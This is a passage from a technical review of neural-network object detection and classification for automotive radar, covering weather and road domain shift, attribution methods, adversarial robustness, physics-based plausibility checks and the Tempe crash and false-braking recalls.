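Zhang and colleagues consider point selection a crucial difference, but they didn't apply both methods to the same recordings, which is possible with K-Radar because it includes the full spectra. Later work shows only that selection has some effect. Sun and colleagues removed every cell weaker than 15% of the strongest one at the same range and retrained their detector with radar alone. Its 3D AP on the official split rose from 50.0 to 51.1 at an IoU of 0.3, but fell from 33.4 to 28.6 at 0.5. The filter had removed clutter and some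 echoes from real vehicles.

Methods for selecting radar points are still changing. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes RTNH+, a successor to RTNH that uses CFAR and removes side lobes to reduce noise from rain, snow, sleet and fog. *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (Jung and Paek, 2026) proposes a percentile-based selection method that preserves the shapes of objects.

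#### Weather mixed up with place

The change of road may also explain some of the lost accuracy. Fog hardly affects a car radar, but RTNH scored 14 points lower in fog when it was trained in normal weather. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (Hamilton and Heckman, 2026) lists the road type for 19 of the 58 K-Radar recordings. The 12 in normal weather come from city streets, highways, an alleyway and a university, while the one in fog and the one in sleet come from mountain roads.

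If the other recordings are similar, a detector trained in normal weather was trained on few or no mountain roads, and part of the drop in performance attributed to weather comes from the change of place. Slopes might explain some of the height errors, because they change how high a distant car appears relative to the radar. The Bosch recordings probably separate weather from place better, since the team drove in eight cities, and that would help explain why rain looked so harmless there.

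Ice on the sensor best explains the snow results, and a change of location best explains the fog result. Point selection and location are both plausible explanations for the disagreement over rain, but the experiments can't separate them.

### From the highway into town

Zhang and colleagues tested a change of road directly, using RTNH and the Bosch data. They matched the training sets by number of labelled objects (200,000 each) rather than number of frames, because city frames average about 8.1 sedans and highway frames 4.1. They report results as 3D average precision (AP) for sedans.

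| Training roads | Tested in cities | Tested on rural roads | Tested on highways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 38.64 | 47.75 | 45.76 |
| Highway | 30.31 | 48.49 | 48.35 |
| Mixed | 35.25 | 50.78 | 47.84 |

The highway-trained detector scored 18 points lower in cities than on highways. More than half of that drop is because cities are harder, since even the city-trained detector scored only 38.64 there. The remaining 8.3 points come from the domain shift. In the opposite direction, the city-trained detector lost only 2.6 points on highways.

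The highway-trained detector also had about twice as many training frames, roughly 49,000 against 25,000, because it takes more highway frames to collect 200,000 objects. The extra frames evidently didn't make up for the lack of city training data. Cities have denser traffic, and their buildings and roadside equipment add radar echoes.

Training on rural roads worked well almost everywhere. It gave scores of 48.07 on highways and about 53.6 on rural roads, where the city-trained and highway-trained detectors both scored more than five points lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rural driving includes some city and some highway conditions, since it ranges from small towns to open roads, with German speed limits between 50 and 100 km/h.

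They also state that changing the road matters less than changing the weather, because the road doesn't affect how radar waves travel. This holds for snow on K-Radar, but in the Bosch data the 8.3 points from highway to city are slightly more than the 7.4 points from rain to normal weather. A manufacturer with only the Bosch recordings would have good reason to collect more data on city streets before collecting more in rain.

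### Later tests on K-Radar

Of the 2024 study's arguments, the one for keeping training and test recordings separate has the strongest later support. In November 2026, *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception*, which has the same lead author, compared the official split with a split by whole recordings. The tests used a transformer detector, and the figures are 3D AP.

| Input | Sedans, official split | Sedans, separate recordings | Pedestrians, official split | Pedestrians, separate recordings |
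|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point cloud | 50.9 | 41.5 | 36.9 | 0.1 |
| Spectrum with a speed axis | 51.6 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with pretraining | 55.3 | 47.3 | 43.4 | 18.5 |

With point clouds, pedestrian detection failed almost completely under the stricter split, and the score for buses and trucks fell from 39.2 to 20.6. The stricter split removes near-copies of the test frames from training, but it also uses different test recordings, which may be harder, so the comparison mixes the two effects. Either way, the official split is a poor guide to how well the detector would find a pedestrian on a new drive.

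Keeping speed as a separate dimension of the spectrum, instead of averaging over all speeds, raised the score for pedestrians on separate recordings from 0.8 to 14.9. Micro-Doppler may explain this, since the pattern of moving legs should change less from street to street than the surroundings do.

The pretraining needs no labels. It hides part of each spectrum, smears the visible part as gaps in a measurement would, and trains the network to fill in what is missing. Unlike random noise, an object's echo spreads over neighbouring cells and can be partly predicted from them, so the network learns to pick out the structured part of the signal. On the official split, a pretrained network given a quarter of the labels scored slightly higher than one without pretraining given all of them. However, the version with a speed axis processed only about 10 frames a second on an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre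 processor, compared with about 114 for point clouds, though the researchers had not fully optimised the software.

On the official split, RTNH looks little affected by weather. Peng and colleagues' review reports scores of 49.9 in normal weather, 50.6 in light snow and 44.5 in heavy snow. Zhang and colleagues, using mixed training and separate recordings for training and testing, got 17.75 in heavy snow. The official split makes the task much easier because the detector trains on other frames from the same snowstorm, though the two settings differ in other ways too.

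#### Weather kept out of training

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained several detectors on K-Radar's normal, rain and sleet recordings and tested them in all seven kinds of weather. The radar-only RTNH scored 61.93 in light snow and 31.63 in heavy snow, measured in bird's-eye view at an IoU of 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' test, RTNH trained on normal-weather recordings had scored 18.26 and 11.03 in bird's-eye view.

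This suggests that training on rain and sleet may prepare a detector for snow it has never seen. That would help carmakers, who can find rain more easily than snowstorms. But the two studies used different splits, and Li and colleagues didn't train a second RTNH on snow for comparison, so their result doesn't measure the effect of leaving snow out of training. RTNH was again weak on height, scoring 72.43 in bird's-eye view and 10.36 in 3D in fog.

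Their own method adapts a detector that combines lidar with radar. It adds noise to the lidar's feature map, then removes the noise in three steps, guided by the radar's features. Two fixed networks are used in training. One is a detector trained in normal weather, which must still find the vehicles in the repaired map. The other was trained to distinguish normal weather from bad, and it should classify the repaired map as normal.

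Li and colleagues tested a method that repairs only the lidar data and treats the radar as the stable sensor, so it does not correct for a radar covered in ice. After training on normal weather and light snow, the method reached a 3D AP of 25.61 in heavy snow, compared with 16.57 for an earlier lidar-radar detector. In a separate timing test, it increased the processing time per frame from 30 to 71 milliseconds.

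Automatic labelling is a more direct way to fill gaps in the weather covered by training data. Peng and colleagues describe RTNH-AL, which uses a lidar detector to label radar spectra, and report that the radar detector improved when those labels covered a wider variety of weather. Lidar works poorly in fog and snow, so its labels are likely to be least accurate in the conditions for which radar data are scarcest.

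#### Naming objects and recognising places

Hamilton and Heckman's test is closer to classification. Their network converts a radar spectrum into a written list of the objects ahead, and one of the test's scores measures how well the listed types match the true ones, regardless of position. They trained it on 12 recordings, none of them in fog or light snow. The radar networks' F1 scores stayed above 0.44 in every kind of weather tested, while a camera version's score fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow.

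The result suggests that radar still carries useful information about object types in unfamiliar weather, but it may look stronger than it is. About 79% of the training labels that *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* counts in K-Radar are sedans, so a network that often guesses "sedan" would be right fairly often. Hamilton and Heckman also warn that they had only one test recording for each kind of bad weather and that their network has not necessarily learned to ignore the weather.

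Evidence from outside K-Radar agrees with the Bosch result on rain. *4DRaL* (2026) tested place recognition, in which a car works out where it is by comparing its current radar data with stored data, in this case from a daytime drive. The top radar match was correct for 88.4% of queries at night, 90.1% in moderate rain and 88.1% in heavy rain. Lidar's accuracy fell from 94.4% at night to 87.7% in heavy rain. Large fixed structures probably help a network recognise a place, so stable place recognition doesn't guarantee stable detection of cars.

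No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the highway-to-city test, or run the snow test with equal training sets on another dataset. Peng and colleagues' review lists one candidate for the snow test, MAN TruckScenes, a public set of 30,000 frames recorded from trucks in conditions including rain and snow. Its usefulness would depend on how many separate snowy drives it contains and whether some of the normal-weather drives cover the same roads.

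## Finding out what a radar network relies on

A drop in accuracy on a new road doesn't show which part of the radar data caused the network's errors. With a camera classifier, an engineer can highlight the pixels that most affected an answer and see whether they lie on the pedestrian or on the wall behind. This visual check doesn't work with a radar spectrum, because people can't recognise the objects in it.

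### Pictures that nobody can read

The first difficulty is that radar data is hard to label by hand. *RADIATE* (2020), a radar dataset recorded in bad weather, contains more than 200,000 boxes around road users, which its annotators drew after checking the camera images. *GenRadar* (2021) calls labelling radar frequency plots, or spectra, by hand "a futile endeavor", even with camera footage alongside. Reflections are easier to label than spectra, but *Automated Ground Truth Estimation of Vulnerable Road Users in Automotive Radar Data* (2019) reports that trained experts may need several hours to label a few seconds of them.

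Patel and colleagues avoided this work by calculating their labels from satellite positions. An error of a few metres in one position could have put a garbage container's echo into the training data with the label "baby carriage", and nobody would have noticed the mistake by looking at the patch.

A heat map, which colours each cell by its influence on the network's answer, has the same weakness. It may mark a bright smear in the upper left of the patch, but a viewer who doesn't know where everything stood can't tell whether the smear is part of the object, a neighbour or a side lobe. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2021 that radar needs objective measures of such disturbances because people find the signals hard to interpret.

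*Radar Spectra-Language Model for Automotive Scene Parsing* (2024) trains a network to give each radar spectrum the same numerical description that an existing vision-language model gives the matching camera image, so that users can search spectra with ordinary words. This helps show what information a spectrum contains, but not which part of it a particular classifier uses.

### Blanking part of a patch

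Occlusion is the simplest way to find that out. Take the patch that Patel and colleagues showed in 2019, with the construction barrier in the centre and another object's echo in the upper left corner. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the whole patch and note the barrier's score and probability.
2. Replace a block of cells with the background level.
3. Run the network again and note how far the score and probability fall.
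4. Restore the block, move to the next one and repeat.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a network with only three classes gives the full patch scores of 3 for barrier, 1 for car and 0 for stop sign, so the barrier has a probability of 84%. Blanking the barrier's front edge lowers its score to 2.5 and its probability to 77%. Blanking the neighbour's echo in the corner instead lowers the barrier's score to 1.5 and its probability to 55%. The network would depend more on the neighbour's echo than on the barrier's front edge.

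The block size should depend on the radar's resolution. In this patch of 64 by 66 cells, one resolution step covers about two cells in range and 16 in angle. A block much smaller than that leaves most of a peak in place, so the network's output may barely change. Covering the patch with blocks of 4 by 16 cells takes about 64 runs.

The replacement values also matter. A block of zeros with sharp edges never occurs in a real spectrum, so the score may fall because the input is strange rather than because the echo is missing. DeepHybrid would tolerate zeros better because its patches are already empty between the detected peaks.

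Over-confidence can also hide the effect. If the barrier's score were 10 instead of 3, losing three points would lower its probability only from 99.98% to 99.66%. For networks as over-confident as those of 2021, the scores before softmax are the better measure.

### Following the gradient

Gradient-based attribution needs far fewer runs. The gradient measures how much a class score would change if one cell became slightly brighter. Training already computes gradients for the weights, and extending the same calculation back to the input gives them for every cell of the patch at once.

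A plain gradient can miss an important echo. Imagine a network whose barrier score depends on the brightness a of the barrier's echo and the brightness b of the neighbour's:

F = min(a + b, 1)

Both echoes have a brightness of 1. The score is at its maximum of 1, so making either echo slightly brighter doesn't change it, and both gradients are zero. Occlusion also fails, because blanking one echo leaves the score at 1. The score falls to 0 only when both echoes are blank.

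Integrated gradients solve this problem by starting from a baseline x₀, such as an empty patch, and brightening it gradually until it becomes the real patch x. The attribution of cell i is

φ(i) = (x(i) − x₀(i)) · ∫ ∂F/∂x(i) dα

with the gradient taken at x₀ + α(x − x₀) as α runs from 0 to 1. In the example, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each echo gets an attribution of 0.5. The two add up to 1, the difference in score between the real patch and the empty one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis from images, gives this sum as a general property of the method. The choice of baseline remains a weak point, since an empty patch is as unnatural as a block of zeros.

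Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works on the output of a convolutional layer instead of the input. It weights each filter's output grid by the gradient averaged over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The last convolutional layer of the 2019 network works on a grid of about 16 by 16 cells, each covering 31 cm of range, or twice the radar's range resolution. The resulting map would therefore blur the depth profile, the most detailed information in the patch.

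*A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (2021) also describes a method that covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output for it. Because a mask can hide several places at once, the method can detect when either of two echoes would have been enough on its own.

Shapley values likewise average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied imaging radar in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*. They object that the standard calculation assumes independent features, which makes it invalid for models with many inputs. The objection applies strongly to the barrier's patch, where a single small reflector fills about 2 by 16 cells. Deleting a random half of those cells leaves a pattern that no radar could measure.

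### What a shortcut would look like

A shortcut is a pattern that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the object. If the echo in the corner always accompanied the barrier in training, the network could learn to recognize the barrier partly by the second peak to its upper left. It would do well on new drives through the same layout, but if someone rearranged the objects, the second peak would be missing from the barrier's patch and might appear beside a bicycle.

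Patel and colleagues found that fading the distant cells raised accuracy, which fits such a shortcut but doesn't prove it. Heat maps in *FFAM* (2024) show that a lidar detector also uses the background and neighbouring objects. The direct test for radar would be to remove the neighbouring object from the track and drive past the barrier again.

Side lobes could produce a shortcut that is harder to find. Without a window function, a row of antennas has its first side lobes about 1.4·λ/D from the main peak, each with about 5% of the peak's power. For the 2019 radar, that is 0.17 rad, or 5 m to the side at a distance of 30 m. Suppose a car was parked 5 m from the stop sign on the training track, and on one route both were the same distance from the radar. The car's side lobe would land on the sign. If the car had a radar cross-section of 10 m², the side lobe would be as strong as the return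 from an object of about 0.5 m².

The network could learn this lobe as part of the sign's echo, but the lobe would be missing on a street without the car. Because the lobe lies in the undimmed centre of the patch, fading can't remove it and occlusion can't separate it from the sign. A radar with half the aperture would put the lobe 10 m from the car, so the shortcut could also fail on the original street after a change of sensor.

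### Attribution studies on car radar

Few researchers have applied these methods to automotive radar. The most informative work is Tatarchenko and Rambach's *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (2023). They designed a classifier, RefHist, that can work when individual measurements are missing, so they could delete a value without making up a replacement.

RefHist receives one object's reflections, each with a range, a radial speed, a radar cross section and three position coordinates. For each of these six quantities, it counts how many reflections fall into each of 20 bins, leaving out any deleted values. Three ordinary layers then use the 120 counts to classify the object as one of five types, which are car, pedestrian, two-wheeler, overridable object (such as a manhole cover) and underridable object (such as a bridge).

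The data consisted of about 189,000 samples from test tracks and real traffic, and the researchers kept all samples from each object track in the same set. They compared RefHist with a slightly enlarged DeepReflecs, for which they had to replace deleted values with zeros. The table shows class-averaged accuracy after they deleted some of the sideways positions.

| Sideways positions deleted | RefHist | DeepReflecs |
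|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.866 |
| 5% | 0.899 | 0.431 |
| 90% | 0.881 | 0.228 |

RefHist hardly uses the sideways position. DeepReflecs's fall to 0.431 doesn't show that it depends heavily on this quantity, because the zeros are themselves a new input. Blanked spectra have the same problem, as described above. DeepReflecs passes on only the maximum of each feature, so a single odd value can change the result for the whole object.

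Deleting 90% of the height values harmed RefHist much more, and it then confused underridable objects with cars, pedestrians and overridable objects. This agrees with simple geometry, since a bridge differs from a manhole cover mainly in its height. (The paper attributes the largest heights to overridable objects, apparently a slip for underridable ones.)

Tatarchenko and Rambach used the same method to explain a single error, in which RefHist had classified a manhole cover as underridable. RefHist gave the right answer after they deleted the largest height value. A cover lies flat on the road, so that value was probably a measurement error or a stray reflection, but they didn't trace its origin. They also don't report how many other errors they could correct this way. An object with ten reflections has 60 values that could be deleted, and one of those deletions may change an uncertain classification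 by chance.

RefHist's counts don't record which speed belongs to which position, yet it outperformed DeepReflecs, which receives complete reflections. Either the pairing of speed and position matters little for this task or DeepReflecs makes poor use of it.

Tatarchenko and Rambach also tested reflections with and without a spectrum patch on their own dataset, a comparison missing from the DeepReflecs and DeepHybrid papers. Adding the spectrum raised the score of DeepReflecs from 0.87 to 0.93 and that of RefHist from 0.90 to 0.94. The spectrum therefore seems to contain information about object type that these networks don't get from reflections, although the combined networks also have more than ten times as many parameters.

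Other heat maps have had less testing. In *Temporal Micro-Doppler Spectrogram-based ViT Multiclass Target Classification*, Nguyen and Do (2025) trained a transformer to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Their Grad-CAM map for a car highlights the bright central line of its micro-Doppler pattern, which they regard as characteristic of the car's motion. They didn't blank out the line or compare the map with the speeds of the body and wheels.

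Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by the strength of the network's internal signals, which tends to be high where the input is bright, so it might produce a map like this even if the network had learned little. Running Grad-CAM on an untrained copy of the network would test this. The experiment was also small. Nguyen and Do trained a network with 107 million parameters on fewer than 100 samples and tested it on 28, of which it classified 27 correctly.

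*Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2020) comes closer to a physical check by comparing maps from two networks with the known movements of the human body. The network trained on measured data emphasised some of the noise and, for a fall, only the highest speeds. The one trained on a large and varied synthetic set followed the outline of the whole movement. The comparison covers four test samples and was made by eye, which works here only because people know roughly what speeds a falling body produces.

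### Small changes chosen to mislead

Gradients can also show how to change an input so that the network misclassifies it. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, using 1,752 radar recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. They trained two convolutional networks, A and B, on half the recordings and tested them on a quarter.

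Their attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

x ← clip(x + η·sign(∂L/∂x))

L is the loss for the correct class, and η sets the size of the step. Each step moves every input value slightly in the direction that increases L, and clipping keeps every value within a fixed distance of the original. Accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.00 for network A and from 0.89 to 0.00 for network B.

Random noise is far less harmful than an optimised change of the same size, because its effects largely cancel. If the score were a weighted sum of the input values, with weights of equal size, n random changes of equal size would typically shift it by √n times the effect of one, while n changes in the worst direction would shift it by n times. Each input has 128 by 128 cells with two values per cell, or 32,768 values, so the optimised change would be about 180 times as effective. This explains how networks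 can fail completely under optimised changes even when researchers trained them with added noise as strong as the signal. In the 2021 road-object tests, the strongest random corruptions still left accuracy well above chance.

The attacker in this experiment knew the network's weights and changed the numbers in its input directly. An attacker on the road would have to send radio signals that arrive at the right moment with the right phase, which the study doesn't test. However, an attacker doesn't always need to know the exact network. Changes calculated for network B lowered the accuracy of A to 0.39, and changes calculated for A lowered B's to 0.41. But both networks had the same training data, which an outsider might not have.

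Czerkawski and colleagues also shifted the recordings in time by up to 20 steps of about 4 ms (8 ms for some longer recordings), which barely alters the recorded movement. The table gives accuracy when each sample is given the shift that is worst for it. Adversarial training means training on samples altered to mislead the network.

| Network and training | Original | Attacked | Worst time shift |
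|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| A, adversarial | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| A, with time shifts | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| A, both | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| B, standard | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| B, adversarial | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| B, with time shifts | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| B, both | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

Adversarial training helped against the attack, but the best result was only 0.40. It also made the time-shift problem considerably worse in network A unless the researchers added shifted samples. Network B became less accurate when trained with shifts, perhaps because it is smaller.

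Changing the input worked better than changing the training alone. The researchers applied a Fourier transform over time to each speed row and kept only the strength, which discards the timing of the movement. Standard accuracy stayed at 0.88 for A and 0.85 for B, while accuracy under attack was 0.58 and 0.27. Adding adversarial training raised the accuracies under attack to 0.81 and 0.80.

The study's most useful result for explanation came from shifting all the speeds in a recording of someone picking up an object. Both networks became highly confident that the person was walking, although the pattern was otherwise the same. They had learned to associate walking with an overall speed rather than with the movement of the limbs. Czerkawski and colleagues point out that such a network could fail on a person walking on a treadmill. A road classifier that had learned the same shortcut could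 also fail on a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, because the pedestrian's radial speed is close to zero.

### Checking the answer against physics

Another approach checks whether the object a network predicts could have produced the measured echoes, without examining how the network reached its prediction. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) develops such a check for the pre-crash car detector described earlier.

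The software uses the predicted box to work out which sides of the car the radar should detect. It divides those sides into 10 cm bins and calculates the expected number of reflections in each bin, with extra ones for the wheels' micro-Doppler signature. It also calculates the expected echo strength from the radar equation and the angle of each surface. Then it measures how far the actual reflections are from their expected places, and compares their distribution along each side and their strength with the expected values.

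The software measures disagreement with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one distribution must move to match the other. If the measured reflections have the expected pattern but lie one bin farther along the side, the distance is one bin. The software repeats the comparison with the box turned by −10 to +10 degrees in one-degree steps. It rescales each of the three distances to run from 0 to 1 across these 21 headings, adds the three together for each heading, and chooses the heading with the lowest total.

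| Heading error, 1,192 test frames | Network alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Frames off by less than 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames off by 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |

The correction clearly helped on these recordings, but they show only one car in a hall with a stationary radar. The test set amounts to only about ten runs of about 120 frames each, so the very small p-value that Engert and colleagues report overstates the certainty. In a separate test on 7,324 frames, they gave the software the true heading and it still turned the box by 3.35° on average, so the check can't reliably reject a heading that is wrong by 3°.

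The software would miss many other errors. It never checks the object's class, because it always uses the expected echo of a four-wheeled car. If the network misclassified a guardrail as a car, the software would look for the angle at which the guardrail most resembles one. It also leaves the box's position and size unchanged, can't fix a reversed heading and has nothing to check when the network misses a car.

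Even for real cars, the scoring can't flag a bad detection. The software scales each distribution to a total of 1 before comparing them, so a detection with only a tenth of the expected reflections counts as a perfect match if they form the right pattern. It then rescales across the candidate angles, so some angle looks comparatively good in every frame, even when they all fit badly. To reject an answer, the software would need an absolute score and a threshold, tested on objects that aren't cars.

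To check an object's class, one could calculate the echo expected from each class and compare them all with the measurement. This might work for a moving cyclist, who has a distinctive micro-Doppler signature, but would be much harder for a parked bicycle, which has none.

### A tool for engineers or evidence of safety

The case for using explanations to develop better networks is fairly strong. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes a camera network for finding bus chargers, whose developers used heat maps to help identify spurious detections and then to guide the creation of extra training data. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (2022) uses Shapley values to improve a network for millimetre-wave radar. Tatarchenko and Rambach suggest that their deletions could guide data collection and sensor design,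 since a better height measurement may be worth its cost if height matters most.

Some explanations are hard to verify. A heat map in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) gives high importance to the edge of a weather radar's coverage. The paper suggests that storms were moving in from outside, but also says that the result can be considered an artifact. In *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Robust and Explainable Analysis* (2023), the attributions for two classifiers of radio emissions were "completely different". The classifiers may have used different features, but someone who can't read the signals can't easily tell whether they did or whether the attribution method is unstable.

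The two views conflict less than they seem to, because finding a fault takes less evidence than supporting a safety claim. To find a fault, an engineer needs one suspicious pattern and can then confirm it by experiment, as Czerkawski and colleagues did by shifting the speeds. A safety claim needs evidence that no serious shortcut remains, including in places where nobody has recorded data. A heat map that shows no suspicious pattern is weak evidence of that, since the method may miss a redundant echo or mistake a side lobe for the object.

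None of these studies tested whether an explanation can predict a failure in a new scene. The 2021 road-object experiment would have suited such a test, because its ten networks had nearly equal accuracy in the first scene and differed more in the second. An engineer could use occlusion in the first scene alone to measure how strongly each network depends on neighbouring echoes, then check whether the networks that depend on them most lose the most accuracy after the objects move.

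## How a wrong class reaches the brakes

A classifier passes an object's class to other software, which predicts the object's path and brakes if that path crosses the car's own. A wrong class can therefore produce a wrong prediction, as happened several times in the six seconds before an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the system's decisions in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system combined a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, so the crash was not a test of a radar-spectrum network. The radar supplied only the first of the classes listed below, and the lidar supplied the rest.

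### From class to path in Tempe

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at night, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 72 km/h. Its software had four classes, and each came with an assumption about movement:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually continue along that lane.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assumed goal, but the software could predict a crossing from her movement if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.
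- An "other" object, meaning an unknown one, would stay where it was.

Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
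| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Two errors produced these paths. Each change of class erased the evidence that she was moving sideways, so the software treated a walking person as stationary. When a class lasted long enough to build a new history, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software assumed she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. A more stable class would have fixed the first error but not necessarily the second.

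A vote over several seconds, like the one that helped Patel and colleagues' network in 2019, would have smoothed out some of the changes in class, but it could not have given the right one, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the software detected an emergency.

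### The second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

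The earlier errors probably contributed more to the crash than the loss of that one second. Calculating roughly from its speed, the car needed 42 m to stop. It would travel about 26 m in the 1.4 seconds it took to build up to a deceleration of 7 m/s² at the permitted rate, and another 16 m before stopping. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was still about 46 m away, so it could have stopped within its own limits if the software had predicted that she would cross.

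At 1.2 seconds before impact, a little over 20 m remained. Braking immediately under the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 km/h to about 57 km/h. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 40 km/h with the same maximum deceleration.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. The wrong classes were one of several failures that led to the crash, and Uber had relied on the operator to catch failures of that kind.

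The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation tested the timing of the braking but not the recognition of a person with a bicycle.

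After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is weaker evidence than a test on new scenes, because the result comes from Uber and from a case its engineers already knew.

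### Braking for a fence

A system that brakes too readily is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect the car to brake. In May 2015, Honda recalled 19,502 Acura MDX and RLX cars in the United States because their emergency braking could mistake metal fences or guardrails for obstacles. The system used millimetre-wave radar (Acura, 2015).

Honda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-301* (2015), filed with the US road-safety regulator, records that the first complaint came from Japan in November 2013, after a car braked with nothing in front of it and another vehicle hit it from behind. Honda examined the returned parts and found nothing wrong, then made 94 test drives without reproducing the failure. A second complaint followed in June 2014, and Honda reproduced the failure that October.

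The error occurred only when the car was driving beside an iron fence while another vehicle accelerated in front of it. Honda traced it to "short-distance combining processing" in the system's programmed logic and to an incorrectly recognised target. The report doesn't define the term, but the wording suggests that the software merged echoes that lay close together. If so, echoes from the fence and the accelerating vehicle might together have looked like an obstacle ahead. Honda corrected the problem with a software update.

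This was an error in programmed logic, and nothing in the report suggests that a neural network was involved, but it is still a useful warning about testing networks. If each of the 94 drives had the same independent chance of triggering the failure, 94 drives without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 3% per drive. A failure that occurs in one drive out of a thousand would probably have gone unnoticed in these tests, but it would occur regularly among thousands of owners driving every day.

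A complaint about false braking isn't always evidence of a radar fault. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of the 2017 and 2018 Nissan Rogue after 843 complaints, including reports of 14 crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2019). Nissan says in a letter to owners (2019) that the braking system uses radar, but this doesn't show that the radar caused the complaints. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* identifies the front camera's software as the cause of the sudden braking that led to a 2026 recall.

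NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers a larger case involving an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. The agency reviewed 347 reports of possible false braking, 24 of which involved a crash. Three versions of one braking system failed at similar rates, while a different system on the same models and model years had far fewer claims. Because the trucks were otherwise comparable, the braking system's design is a more likely explanation than the roads. The document doesn't identify the sensor responsible.

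### How small a probability should stop a car

The two dangers have to be weighed against each other. Here is an illustration with invented costs. Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian is 20 times as bad as stopping for nothing, and that these are the only two outcomes that matter. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, driving on has an expected cost of 20p and braking has an expected cost of 1 − p. Braking is better when

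20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

which is about 4.8%. The car should therefore brake for an object that is almost certainly something else.

Now suppose that the network gives a pedestrian probability of 2%, but 20% of such objects are really pedestrians.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as the network states | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 20%, in reality | 4.00 | 0.80 |

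The car drives on because it relies on the network's figure, although driving on is actually five times as harmful as braking. An ordinary level of confidence is enough to cause this error. If the network gives 98% to "stop sign", at most 2% is left for all the other classes together, and the networks tested in the second scene in 2021 were often too confident in the class they chose.

The expected calibration error can miss this problem because it covers only the class the network chose, while the braking decision in this example depends on the small probability given to a class it did not choose. A network could be well calibrated on its first choices and still underestimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian. To check this, an engineer would collect objects to which the network gave a pedestrian probability of about 2% and count how many were pedestrians. This takes a lot of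 data, because even among 1,000 independent objects, a true rate of 2% would typically give 20 pedestrians, plus or minus four or five.

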